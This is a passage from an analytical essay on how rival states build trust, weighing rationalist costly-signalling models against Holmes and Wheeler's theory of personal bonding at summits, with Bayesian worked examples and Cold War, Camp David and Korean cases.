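Even so, a minority of such people can make cooperation irrational for everyone else. Suppose that there is only one round, with the payoffs used earlier, so that a benign player should cooperate if the chance that his partner will cooperate is at least 1/2. With prior trust of 2/3, that chance is 2/3 if all benign players cooperate, but exactly 1/2 if only three quarters of them do. If another 5% of benign players defect, a perfectly rational benign player should defect as well. Doubts about his partner's confidence are enough to change his choice, even though his trust in his partner's preferences is still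 2/3.

Playing the game repeatedly did not reduce the pessimism, as behaviour changed little between the beginning and end of a session. Anarchy cannot explain it either, because all the players faced the same rules and many cooperated. Yoder and Haynes therefore look for its causes in individual psychology, national culture and the institutions that shape a government's decisions. They cite earlier experiments by Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw, who found that some people are more inclined than others to think the worst.

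Recent evidence on whether costly signals work is also mixed, according to Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

### Are students a good guide to governments?

The students stood to lose only a few cents by misjudging a partner, and they were neither elected nor trained to make such judgements. Yoder and Haynes argue that this matters less for some of their findings than for others. If students are less experienced and less careful than officials, they should depart from a rational model more often. The students still responded to changes in the stakes as the model predicts, so officials probably would too. But the same argument weakens the evidence that the model is too optimistic about cooperation, because officials who reason better than students might cooperate more often than the students did.

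Many of the experiment's participants were majors in a highly ranked economics programme, so they were not typical students, and their feedback suggested that they largely understood the game. Alex Mintz and colleagues had found that undergraduates and military officers differ in their choices, the information they gather and how they respond to uncertainty. Yoder and Haynes reply that officers are not civilian policymakers, and that people are likely to differ less in an abstract game than in response to a realistic story.

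Their reply is reasonable, but an official may know more than a student without being more willing to trust a rival. Someone who has spent twenty years studying an adversary has firmer opinions about it and more ways to explain away a surprise. The payoffs may also have made cooperation easier than it would be in reality. A player who cooperated alone missed out on 33 cents but lost no money he already had, whereas a government that withdraws its troops alone may lose territory it holds. People tend to mind losses more than missed gains, so leaders could be more cautious than the students.

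The directions of the effects are therefore more reliable than the exact success rates. The experiment gives good reason to expect a larger concession to persuade more than a smaller one, but no reason to expect that two peaceful governments would succeed 40 or 54 per cent of the time.

### Why would a receiver discount a concession?

Everyone in the laboratory knew how much a hostile player stood to gain from defecting, but real governments have to guess how much a hostile rival would gain. Officials in the same government may agree that a rival has withdrawn 50,000 troops and still disagree about whether a hostile rival would have done so.

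A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that any benign state would make a certain concession, and let q be the proportion of hostile states that, in the receiver's opinion, would make it too. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the receiver's trust after the concession should be

t / (t + q(1 − t)).

In Kydd's separating equilibrium, q is zero, so trust rises to 1 whatever its starting level. The table shows what happens when the receiver is less sure.

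| Prior trust (t) | q = 0 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

With the payoffs used earlier, a benign receiver cooperates only if its trust reaches 1/2, which requires q to be no more than t/(1 − t). At t = 1/3, the receiver is willing to cooperate even if it believes that half of all hostile states would make the same concession. At t = 0.1, it must believe that no more than one in nine would. The most suspicious governments therefore need to be the most confident that an enemy would not fake the concession, but people who think a rival is probably hostile often think it is cunning too.

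Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied such receivers in survey experiments on motivated reasoning, the habit of examining unwelcome information more critically than welcome information. They found that people discount signals that contradict what they already believe. In the formula, a person's q depends on their t. Someone who already distrusts a country thinks a hostile government would easily have made the concession, while someone who thinks well of the country believes no hostile government would have made it.

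This can cause a concession to divide the people it was meant to reassure. Suppose one official puts the chance that a rival is benign at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.6. If both think that a quarter of hostile states would make a certain concession, their estimates rise to 0.31 and 0.86. If both think that only a twentieth would, their estimates rise to 0.69 and 0.97, and the gap between them narrows from 0.5 to 0.28. But if the sceptic thinks that any hostile state would make the concession, while his colleague thinks that only a quarter would, his estimate stays at 0.1 and hers rises to 0.86, which widens the gap to 0.76.

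The calculation also shows that an unequal reaction isn't proof of bias. When both officials set q at a quarter, the sceptic's estimate rises by 21 points and his colleague's by 26, though both follow the same rule. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) describes a better test. Rational observers who start with the same beliefs and the same degree of uncertainty should respond to a costly signal in the same way. If they don't, something other than their starting point affects how they interpret it.

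A leader's reputation can make the problem worse. When a leader known for preferring force offers to close military bases, foreigners may suspect a trick because the offer is out of character. The same offer from a leader known to be conciliatory fits what they already think of him. Even a receiver who believes the offer is sincere may decline to match it if doing so would leave the receiver's state militarily weaker.

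### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Yarhi-Milo examined how governments judged their adversaries. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former decision-makers and intelligence officials. Her cases were American judgements of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

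Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary. In the first, they look at its costly actions other than changes in its weapons, such as signing an arms treaty, joining a binding institution or withdrawing from a foreign war. In the second, they look at its military capabilities, and worry more as its forces grow and less as they shrink. Both are rationalist, because in both observers respond to things that a hostile state would find costly to fake. The third, her own selective attention thesis, is that what observers notice depends on who they are and what their job is.

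To tell these explanations apart, she checked whether officials' assessments changed when a given explanation predicted they would, and whether officials cited the relevant evidence to explain their views. For example, if costly actions matter most, officials should revise their assessments when an arms treaty is signed, but if capabilities matter most, they should do so only once the adversary begins to scrap weapons, unless they already anticipate the reductions.

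The documents fitted selective attention best. Leaders relied on their own theories of how the adversary worked and on vivid information, which Yarhi-Milo defines as concrete, personal and emotionally engaging. One important example was their impressions of the adversary's leaders from personal meetings. Leaders sometimes ignored costly signals altogether. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they could count and track over many years and knew more about than anyone else did.

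Leaders can read almost any event as a signal if they hold a theory that links it to a rival's intentions. A president who believes that governments start wars to distract their people from trouble at home will see riots in a rival's capital as a sign of coming aggression, though an adviser who does not share that belief will not. A hawkish official can similarly attribute a rival's arms cuts to a weak economy and conclude that they reveal nothing about its aims abroad. This conclusion may be reasonable, because if the rival could not afford the weapons, it gave up little by cutting them, and a high value of q is correct.

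Soviet actions during the Carter years could be read in opposite ways. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty, which called for limiting each side to 2,250 strategic missiles and bombers. That December it invaded Afghanistan. It intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, while expanding and modernising its forces. An American official could have cited the treaty as a reassuring signal or the interventions as an alarming one, and both were costly. A theory in which observers watch for costly acts doesn't explain how they should weigh one against another.

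Yarhi-Milo's evidence is less decisive for intelligence services than for leaders. She finds that American intelligence assessments in the Carter case fit both her own explanation and the capabilities explanation, since both predict that analysts would concentrate on Soviet weapons. Under the capabilities explanation, they did so because weapons reveal intentions; under hers, they did so because counting weapons was what they did best. The weakness in her account of leaders is that, as she acknowledges, it cannot predict when anyone will change his mind, only that hawks will be slower than doves to find a gesture reassuring. It is also easier to call a piece of information vivid after it has changed a leader's mind than before. She reduces this problem by comparing people in the same government, who were watching the same adversary at the same time.

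Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) found in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat their impressions of each other as credible evidence of sincerity, alongside costly signals. Their main examples are Neville Chamberlain's judgement of Germany in the late 1930s and Ronald Reagan's of the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. They also discuss, more briefly, the 1961 Vienna summit between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev as a case of bad impressions. They offer the cases as a test of whether their theory is plausible, which is suitably modest given how few leaders they study.

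Eric Min analysed over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, and argues that material actions shaped policymakers' perceptions more than any diplomatic communication. This supports the rationalist emphasis on deeds. But he also argues that private messages, which the theory treats as costless, were a more precise channel than costly public statements, and the simple theory predicts the reverse. Min studied crisis bargaining, where governments usually need to judge whether the other side will fight. A government that is good at judging this from troop movements may still be bad at judging whether its rival would prefer to live in peace.

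### Does the rationalist account survive?

The model correctly describes much of how costly signals work. Players in Yoder and Haynes's study became more trusting when cooperation was costlier, and they were right to. But the model fails to predict how much trust a signal will produce, because it leaves out differences in how receivers interpret it.

Part of this gap is easy to fill without abandoning rationalism. Kydd's model can allow receivers to disagree about what a hostile state would find costly, as in the calculation with q. To reassure a rival, a state then has to find out what that rival thinks an enemy would never do. It could consider how a suspicious official would explain away a concession, and choose one that rules out those explanations. If he is likely to say that the state is cutting its army only to save money, it could instead pay to move bases away from the border. This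 makes the sender's task harder, but the task still depends on costs and beliefs.

A leader who never considers the signal is a more serious difficulty for the model. Bayes' rule describes how to use the evidence someone considers, so it doesn't cover evidence they ignore. Rationalists therefore need a theory of attention, and Yarhi-Milo provides the beginnings of one. It implies that a state has at least two audiences in a rival's capital, which may respond to different things. Destroying missiles under inspection should impress analysts who have counted them for years, but may not impress a president. A frank conversation may change the president's mind while his intelligence service reports, correctly, that nothing has changed in practice.

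The laboratory results count against the strictest version of Wheeler's claim that a bond must come before accurate interpretation, since anonymous strangers learned something true about each other without one. The results do not refute the claim for rival states, because the players had no history of enmity and knew exactly what each move cost. People who have been enemies for decades may need more than clear payoffs before they take a concession at face value.

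Hall and Yarhi-Milo's findings do not establish bonding trust either. A leader who is more confident after a summit because his counterpart seemed sincere still has only calculating trust, based on evidence little better than cheap talk. Chamberlain's impressions of Hitler helped persuade him that Germany would keep the Munich agreement of September 1938, but Germany broke it within six months.

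## How can a personal meeting create trust?

According to rationalist theories, a meeting between two leaders should change very little, because a hostile leader can smile, shake hands and talk about peace as easily as a benign one. Whatever he says is cheap talk. *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes, 2013) reports that political scientists have largely dismissed personal diplomacy for this reason, although leaders and diplomats have insisted for years that there is often no substitute for it. Holmes points out in William & Mary's *facetime vs. face time diplomacy in the age of technology* that leaders were already travelling great distances to meet in the fourteenth century, sometimes at the risk of their lives. They still fly to negotiate climate agreements when they could talk by video.

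Relational theorists offer two explanations of what leaders gain by meeting in person. Marcus Holmes argues that people who meet in person read each other's intentions more accurately. Nicholas Wheeler argues that a meeting can change what the leaders want. A rationalist could accept Holmes's claim if the evidence supported it, because better information helps a leader calculate the risk of betrayal. Wheeler's claim is harder to fit into Kydd's model, where a state's type never changes.

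### How people read intentions in person

Holmes bases his argument on mirror neurons. In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma found that certain neurons in a macaque's brain fired both when the monkey grasped an object and when it watched someone else grasp one. Many neuroscientists think humans have a similar system. According to simulation theory, people understand an action they see by simulating it with the parts of the brain they would use to perform it.

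Holmes extends this idea from hand movements to diplomacy. When two leaders meet in person, they see each other's face and posture and hear each other's voice. Their brains automatically simulate what they observe, which gives each leader an intuition about what the other feels and intends before they have reasoned about it. They can then weigh this intuition against everything else they know. A letter gives them much less evidence, because it contains only words that the sender and the sender's staff chose carefully.

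If this is right, a signal can be credible without being costly. In the previous section, q stood for the proportion of hostile states that would make a given concession. A hostile government might refuse the concession because it is too costly, and a hostile leader might fail to fake a look of relief convincingly because he can't control his face. In both cases q is low, and the receiver has good reason to raise his trust.

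In Holmes's theory, reading intentions well depends heavily on empathy, so people with high emotional intelligence should do better than narcissists, according to a review of his 2018 book, *Face-to-face diplomacy social neuroscience and international relations* (de Posch, 2018). Familiarity, social norms and the strength of a leader's existing beliefs may also matter. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) adds that specific intentions are easier to read than vague ones. A leader may be able to tell whether his counterpart means to sign a treaty this week. But Kydd's t concerns a general preference for returning cooperation over exploiting it, and by Holmes's rule a meeting should reveal that preference less reliably.

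### The dispute over mirror neurons

Some experiments suggest that mirroring captures the purpose of an action as well as the movement. Researchers stimulated volunteers' brains magnetically and measured how strongly their hand muscles responded while they watched someone grasp objects with pliers. The hand closes to grip an object with ordinary pliers but opens to grip one with reverse pliers. The volunteers' muscles responded similarly in both cases, as though their brains were following the grasp rather than the motion of the fingers.

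The psychologist Gergely Csibra argues that the evidence from monkeys is incompatible with simulation theories of how people understand actions. A sceptic can also cite the pliers experiment against simulation. If the observer's brain responds the same way to opposite movements, another part of it may already have identified their purpose. Mirroring would then be a result of understanding and could not explain it. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok adds that some patients can still recognise actions that their brain injuries prevent them from performing.

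Simulation may not explain how we understand people's plans, even if it explains how we understand simple actions such as grasping. Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod illustrated this in 2005 with a surgeon who cuts into an anaesthetised patient and a sadist who cuts into a victim. The two can make the same hand movements, so an observer who simulated those movements would not learn how their aims differ. Diplomats face a harder version of this problem, because a leader can sign a treaty in the same way whether they intend to keep it or break it.

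Relational theorists can reply that a theory of diplomacy does not need mirror neurons, because people plainly learn something from each other's faces and voices, whatever the mechanism. Wheeler has always been cautious about the neuroscience. *Trusting Enemies* (van de Wetering 2018), a review of Wheeler's book of that name, notes that he regards research on mirroring as still in its infancy. He and Holmes later took their conditions for a bond from sociology. The relational reply is fair, but theorists who make it lose Holmes's main reason for expecting leaders' intuitions to be accurate. Whether those intuitions are accurate then has to be settled by testing how well people judge each other.

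### How well do people detect lies?

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of experiments involving more than 24,000 people in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). On average, people correctly judged whether a statement was true or a lie 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

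By Bayes' rule, a leader could learn little at this level of accuracy. Suppose a benign leader truthfully says he wants peace, a hostile one falsely says the same, and the listener believes the first 61 per cent of the time and the second 53 per cent. If the listener starts with t at 0.33 and comes away believing the speaker, his trust should rise only to 0.36. If he starts at 0.10, it should rise to 0.11. A good impression would be about as informative as a concession that every benign state and 87 per cent of hostile states would make.

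Two of Bond and DePaulo's other findings raise problems for Holmes's argument. People judged lies more accurately when they could hear them than when they could only see the speaker, although seeing the other person's face is supposed to be the advantage of meeting in person. People also tended to regard those they were interacting with as honest. A meeting might therefore make leaders more trusting without making them better judges of honesty, which a hostile leader could exploit.

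Holmes could reply that the people in most of these experiments were strangers to the liars, watched them briefly and had nothing at stake, while leaders may meet for days, have briefing papers about each other and can return to a doubtful point. But the liars were mostly amateurs, and heads of government have usually spent decades learning to control what they show. It is hard to say which difference is larger.

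Leaders can learn things from a meeting without detecting any lies. A president might notice that his counterpart is genuinely afraid of an attack, or discover which clause of a draft treaty he cares about most. The counterpart may even want him to know this but have failed to convince him in writing. In that case the president needs to recognise sincerity. Participants in Bond and DePaulo's data did this somewhat better than they detected lies, but they still correctly judged only 61 per cent of truthful statements.

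Holmes answers the best-known counterexample differently. According to de Posch, he thinks Chamberlain correctly sensed Hitler's ruthlessness but set the intuition aside, partly out of narcissism. This may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because one can attribute a leader's good judgments to the meeting and his bad ones to his personality. Wheeler relies on research that describes people as excellent judges of trustworthiness in person, and van de Wetering asks a related question about under what conditions we should expect them to be wrong.

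### From fear to suspension

Wheeler's process begins before the leaders meet, when one of them comes to suspect that the other side may be acting from fear, and that his own state's actions may have caused some of that fear. Wheeler and Ken Booth named this capacity "security dilemma sensibility" in 2008. It is less common than one might expect. Leaders who are sure of their own peaceful intentions tend to assume that their rivals can see those intentions, and so conclude that a rival who arms must be planning an attack. Others think a rival is dangerous because of what it is, such as a Communist state, regardless of what it does.

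In his exchange with Jervis and colleagues, Wheeler offers a possible example from June 2018. After meeting Kim in Singapore, Trump cancelled the annual military exercises with South Korea and called them "very provocative", a term North Korea also used. Kim refrained from further nuclear and long-range missile tests. The example is only suggestive, since Trump also said that cancelling the exercises would save a tremendous amount of money.

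A leader who suspects that his rival is not hostile may be wrong, and acting on that mistake could be disastrous. He therefore needs to test his suspicion in person. Wheeler argues that when leaders meet they pick up an "index of trustworthiness", a set of verbal and non-verbal clues that each finds credible because they seem tied to the other's intentions. The term "index" comes from Jervis, who used it for behaviour that seems too closely linked to a person's intentions or capabilities for him to manipulate.

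If the clues are favourable, a bond can begin to form, which Wheeler divides into two parts. The leaders identify with each other's interests, so that each counts the other's security as part of his own. They also come to see each other as human beings, not just as representatives of states. They may still disagree. On Wheeler's account, Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted a peaceful end to the Cold War while arguing bitterly over missile defence. If the process goes far enough, the leaders reach trust as suspension, in which they stop calculating the risk of betrayal.

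The process can take several meetings, or stop halfway. According to Wheeler, the Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, did not bond at their first two formal meetings but did at a private lunch during the United Nations General Assembly in September 1998.

### Is suspension just a very high t?

A leader who puts the probability that a rival is trustworthy (t) at 0.95 will usually act like a leader who has stopped calculating that probability. But the two respond differently when the stakes rise or bad news arrives.

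In the border example, a benign state lost 1 by withdrawing alone and needed t to be at least 1/2. If the loss is L instead, t must be at least L/(1 + L). A leader with t at 0.95 will therefore accept a potential loss of up to 19, but not 20. A leader who has suspended calculation does not make this comparison, so raising the stakes should not change his behaviour.

Suppose the rival does something that a hostile state is ten times as likely to do as a benign one. The calculating leader should lower his estimate from 0.95 to about 0.66. If he stands to lose 3 by cooperating alone, he needs t to be at least 0.75, so he should stop cooperating. A leader who has reached suspension would probably look for an innocent explanation. When North Korea tested short-range missiles in May 2019, Trump said he did not consider it a breach of trust. A leader in suspension might well say this, but so might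 a president who did not want to admit that his policy was failing.

Identifying with a rival's interests goes further than raising t because it can change a leader's own type. In the border example, a hostile state gets 2 if it exploits its rival's restraint and 1 if both show restraint, while a benign rival gets −1 if exploited and 2 if both show restraint. Suppose the hostile state's leader comes to value a fraction w of what his rival gets. Exploiting the rival is then worth 2 − w to him, and mutual restraint is worth 1 + 2w. Once w exceeds 1/3, he prefers mutual restraint and has become a benign type. Signals in Kydd's game cannot do this because they only reveal existing preferences.

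Wheeler's theory would be most valuable if bonding could convert hostile leaders in this way, but Holmes and Wheeler doubt that it can. A leader who wants to take something from his rival may not want reassurance, and may use his understanding of the rival's fears to weaken him. They recall a remark attributed to the emperor Charles V, that he and his cousin Francis were in perfect accord because both wanted Milan. Leaders with completely opposed goals may find it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to bond. The process therefore seems most promising for two leaders who are already benign but do not know this about each other, which is also the case Kydd's model addresses.

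For such leaders, suspension has one clear advantage over calculation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky showed that a misread gesture can draw two benign states into conflict, and a leader who is not watching for betrayal is less likely to react to one ambiguous incident. But he is also less likely to notice a real betrayal in time.

### Four conditions for a bond

Wheeler's book explains what a bond does, but not why some pairs of leaders form one and others do not. To explain this, Holmes and Wheeler draw on the sociologist Randall Collins, who studied why some everyday encounters energise people and others drain them. They adapt the four conditions he names to diplomacy.

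| Condition | What it means for two leaders | What to expect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily co-presence | They are in the same place and can respond to each other's expressions and movements | They pick up fewer cues and fall out of rhythm, so little feeling builds up |
| Barriers to outsiders | Both know who is taking part in the conversation and who is not | Neither can be sure whom he is really talking to |
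| Shared focus of attention | Both see that fear on each side is feeding the conflict, and know that the other sees it | Each blames the other, even if he understands the other's case |
| Shared mood | They identify with each other's interests and see each other's humanity | The talks fall flat, or one leader tries to dominate the other |

The barriers that separate two leaders from outsiders need not be physical. Interpreters, note-takers and advisers sat in the room with Reagan and Gorbachev but did not become part of their conversation. The barrier was more obvious at one of the 2018 meetings between Kim Jong Un and the South Korean president Moon Jae-in, when the two men spent half an hour alone on a bench.

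The order of the last two conditions matters in Holmes and Wheeler's model. Two leaders must first realise that they are trapped in the conflict together, and only then can a shared mood develop. Each must also know that the other has realised this, and neither knows it until they meet. Holmes and Wheeler argue that Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin never got this far. After they met in September 2013, Putin said that they understood each other's arguments and simply did not agree.

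When all four conditions hold, Holmes and Wheeler expect the leaders to "hit it off" and feel connected. When one is missing, they expect the meeting either to produce no connection or to create a negative bond, in which the leaders feel anger, resentment or fear towards each other. Kennedy left the 1961 Vienna summit feeling that Khrushchev had beaten him. In the simplest rationalist model, cheap talk does no harm because receivers ignore it, but Holmes and Wheeler's theory implies that a badly managed summit could leave two countries worse off than no summit.

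The best quantitative evidence they cite comes from speed dating. Daniel McFarland, Dan Jurafsky and Craig Rawlings studied about 1,100 four-minute dates, far more encounters than anyone studying summits has. Personal traits such as height explained a good deal about which couples felt a connection, but the way they talked also mattered. Couples tended to connect when the conversation centred on the woman and the man responded with sympathy and appreciation. Both also showed excitement in their voices, the men by laughing and varying their volume and the women by raising and varying their pitch.

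This shows that an interaction can matter as well as the personalities of the people in it. It supports the four conditions much less strongly, since every couple was in the same room and the researchers did not vary whether outsiders could join in. People may also laugh more because they already like each other. Speed daters hope to make a connection and have no history of war between them, while rival leaders have a long history and may come mainly to avoid giving anything away.

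The four conditions have a more basic weakness. Co-presence and barriers to outsiders are easy to check in advance, but nearly every summit has them, so they cannot explain why only some succeed. The explanation therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions, which are very close to the bonding they are meant to explain. Holmes and Wheeler define shared mood as identifying with the other's interests and seeing his humanity, which Wheeler had already described as the two parts of bonding. The prediction that leaders who share this mood will bond is therefore almost circular.

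They do suggest ways to measure the ingredients and the result separately, for example by studying transcripts of meetings or using existing wearable sensors that record how people speak and how closely they synchronize with each other. Presidents are unlikely to agree to wear these sensors, but junior negotiators might.

### Yarhi-Milo's objections

Keren Yarhi-Milo agrees with Wheeler that leaders learn from meeting each other, and her own archival research supports this. But in her contribution to Jervis and colleagues, she asks whether his theory has its steps in the right order. Wheeler says that leaders must gather an index of each other's trustworthiness before they can bond, but also that they can interpret signals accurately only once they have bonded. This leaves it unclear how they could gather the index in the first place.

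Wheeler replies that he means two kinds of evidence. Signals are public acts of state, such as a troop withdrawal or a state visit, which leaders misread until they have bonded. Before bonding, they can still read the index, which consists of the vivid impressions they form in person. This removes the contradiction but concedes a good deal to the rationalists. A leader who trusts another because of clues he has seen is forming a belief from evidence, so by Wheeler's own account bonding trust begins as calculating trust.

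Yarhi-Milo's second objection is that the theory explains past meetings well but does not predict which future ones will create a bond. Wheeler concedes this and cites his work with Holmes on Collins's four conditions as an attempt to make such predictions. That attempt has not yet succeeded, because two of the conditions are too close to the bond itself to predict it.

She also asks where security dilemma sensibility comes from. If it is a fixed trait, some leaders will never bond with anyone, but if leaders acquire it with experience, veterans should bond more often than newcomers. Wheeler answers that it comes in degrees, and that he and Holmes are studying three traits that may encourage it. The first is generalized trust, the disposition Rathbun describes. The second is self-monitoring, the habit of watching how one comes across to others, which makes a leader more likely to notice when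 his actions frighten a rival. The third is willingness to act on intuition when evidence is thin. Holmes and Wheeler also expect narcissists to do badly, because narcissists can often work out what another person is thinking but struggle to feel what that person feels.

Unlike the four conditions, these traits can be measured before a meeting, so they could give the theory some of the predictive power that Yarhi-Milo finds lacking. But they also weaken its most distinctive claim, because if the leaders' personalities largely determine whether they bond, what happens in the meeting matters less than Holmes and Wheeler say.

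Janice Gross Stein, the other reviewer, objects that Wheeler's requirements are so demanding that his theory may be largely irrelevant to world politics. Only one of his three main cases ended in both bonded trust and an agreement. Wheeler answers that bonding can begin, and be useful, without reaching suspension, as it did between Bush and Gorbachev. This extends the theory to many more meetings, but leaders in those meetings are still calculating, and it is hard to tell a partial bond from a favourable estimate.

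### Do only willing leaders meet?

Leaders choose whom they meet. If they agree to a summit only once they are ready to make a deal, the deal would probably have happened anyway and the meeting deserves little credit for it. De Posch reports that Holmes sets out this objection in his own book.

The record of summits could make meetings look effective even if they had no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 pairs of rival leaders are ready to settle and will do so whether or not they meet, while the other 80 will not settle either way. If 15 of the ready pairs and five of the others hold a summit, 75 per cent of the pairs that meet will reach an agreement, compared with 6 per cent of the pairs that do not.

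Holmes responds partly by choosing negotiations that seemed unlikely to succeed, including the talks between Egypt and Israel. This helps, but an outsider estimating the odds may miss the private readiness that led the leaders to negotiate. In another of his cases, George H. W. Bush put off meeting Gorbachev for most of 1989 because he thought he could learn more about Soviet intentions from other indicators. The two met at Malta only after the Berlin Wall had fallen. Holmes credits their meetings with much of the timing and outcome of German reunification, but the fall of the Wall would have forced both governments to reconsider their positions anyway.

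Holmes and Wheeler acknowledge that this kind of selection may bias their evidence towards success. They also consider a subtler version of the problem, which is whether Kim and Moon were creating a bond when they went off to sit alone or showing that they already had one. They answer that a strong bond involves elation and solidarity, which is more than getting along well enough to meet, and that it can take time to develop even after a first summit. They recommend using declassified records to trace what happened step by step.

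The best evidence against the selection argument comes from pairs who met more than once. Vajpayee and Sharif were willing to meet on all three occasions but bonded only on the third, so willingness alone cannot explain the difference. Failed summits are also evidence against it. Trump and Kim would not have left Hanoi without an agreement in February 2019 if they had already settled everything. But other things may have changed between two meetings. Hosking (2019), in *Trusting enemies*, a largely favourable review of Wheeler's book, draws attention to the background work of other officials. A later meeting may go better because officials have removed obstacles since the last one.

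*Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021), by Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush, examines how visits abroad by 15 leaders over 11 years affected public opinion in the host countries. The researchers compared people whom pollsters had happened to interview just before a visit with people interviewed just after it began, more than 32,000 in all. Approval of the visiting leader rose, and the effect was larger when the news media covered his activities. Because the two groups differed mainly in the date of their interview, the leaders' choice of destination cannot easily explain the result. But the study measures what the public thinks of a visitor, and researchers cannot survey leaders on the same scale about their opinions of each other.

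### The rationalist's answer

A rationalist can accept that meetings are useful. If leaders learn anything from each other's faces, t should change, and Kydd's model can treat an impression as evidence. Talk can also help when both sides already trust each other enough to cooperate. Two hunters who both want the stag have good reason to tell the truth about where they will stand, and two benign governments likewise have good reason to be honest about the timetable for a withdrawal. Cheap talk fails mainly when a speaker would gain by lying, as a hostile leader would if asked whether he was hostile.

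The decision to meet may also be a costly signal in itself. In November 1977 the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament, although Egypt and Israel were still formally at war. His foreign minister resigned over the trip, and much of the Arab world treated it as treason. A leader who was secretly planning another war would have been especially reluctant to make the trip, because he would have needed the allies that Sadat was losing. The visit therefore distinguished Sadat from such a leader in a way that an expensive banquet would not have.

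Stein and Wheeler draw opposite conclusions from this case. Stein argues that the visit led most of Israel's senior leaders to read Sadat's intentions correctly, even though Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely. Israel could then consider giving up the Sinai peninsula in return for recognition and a permanent agreement. Two years of hard bargaining followed, and the resulting peace has lasted. Wheeler replies that Begin did not take the visit as evidence of peaceful intent, and that the treaty required Jimmy Carter's mediation at Camp David.

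Both descriptions could be accurate, since a prime minister can remain unconvinced while his colleagues change their minds. But even on Wheeler's version, Begin signed a treaty with Sadat without having bonded with him. Holmes's account of Camp David, as de Posch summarises it, also gives little support to the idea of a bond, since the meetings between Sadat and Begin went badly and Carter made progress by talking to each of them separately. As a mediator with good information and something to offer, Carter seems to have done what Wheeler expects a bond to do.

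Many meetings do a leader no harm at home and may even help him. In *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2021), Matt Malis and Alastair Smith found that foreign leaders who met the American president became less likely to lose office. A hostile leader would want that benefit as much as a benign one, so observers cannot infer his intentions from his willingness to attend. The same applies to a ruler like Kim, who gained prestige in Singapore by appearing beside an American president. An observer should therefore ask what a particular leader stands to lose by attending, and whether he would lose more if his intentions were hostile.

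If the signalling explanation is right and a meeting creates trust by exposing a leader to his critics, it should work best in front of cameras. The bonding explanation, in which trust comes from two people connecting, predicts that meetings work best in private. Vajpayee and Sharif's lunch fits the bonding prediction and Sadat's speech fits the signalling one, which suggests that the two mechanisms can operate separately. They can also interfere with each other, since a leader performing for an audience at home may find it hard to speak frankly to the person beside him. Secret talks can still be risky for a leader, however, because the other side can leak them.

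### Can leaders bond by video?

Video calls offer another way to distinguish between the explanations, because they transmit words, voices and most facial expressions without putting leaders in the same room. A good video link should provide much of the benefit of a meeting if meetings work by giving leaders information, but very little if leaders need to be physically together.

Collins is sceptical of distance media, and Holmes and Wheeler mostly agree with him. Studies from before 2020 found that users thought video conferencing cold and impersonal, and rated the quality of interaction lower than in person. The camera usually shows only the head, and may lose fleeting expressions. Video also weakens the barrier to outsiders, since a leader cannot see who is out of shot. Holmes and Wheeler think calls and messages are most useful for bringing leaders to a summit, but they leave the question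 open. For example, they suggest that researchers could ask whether the letters Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged during the Cuban missile crisis repaired some of the damage from Vienna.

Nathan Bos and colleagues tested this more directly in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (2002). Their participants played a game in which everyone gained if all cooperated, but each could profit by exploiting the others. Between rounds, each group talked in person, by video, by audio or by text chat. Groups that used text cooperated least. Groups that used video or audio did nearly as well as those that met in person, but took longer to reach full cooperation and were more vulnerable to opportunistic behaviour.

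Audio did about as well as video, so seeing a face seems to have added little to hearing a voice. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding about lies and counts against Holmes's emphasis on facial expression. Trust was slower to form and more fragile in the remote groups, which suggests that sharing a room does add something. But the participants were strangers playing for small stakes, and they cooperated well without becoming friends.

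In *The Missing Sense of Peace* (2021), Isabel Bramsen and Anine Hagemann studied peace diplomacy that the pandemic had forced online. They argued that adversaries lost much of the informal contact that brings them closer, such as talking over coffee after a difficult session. A video call ends when the agenda is finished, but negotiators staying in the same hotel will probably meet again at breakfast. That extra time together could help them form a bond, or give each more evidence about the other.

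## What do the historical cases show?

Both sides cite the end of the Cold War as evidence. Kydd applied his model of costly signals to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. Wheeler treats Gorbachev's relationship with Ronald Reagan as his clearest example of bonding trust. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, also argued that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because Gorbachev made concessions in the same years that he met Reagan at four summits. But the two explanations differ on when officials should have changed their minds, and the archives show what many of them believed at the time.

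### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and his early offers carried little risk for him. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, which a hostile leader could also have proposed without expecting to carry it out. Later in 1986 he told his negotiators at a conference in Stockholm to accept on-site inspections of military activities in Europe. This was riskier, at least for him, because the General Staff, the Ministry of Defence and the KGB all opposed it. The chief of the General Staff accused the Soviet negotiator of treason.

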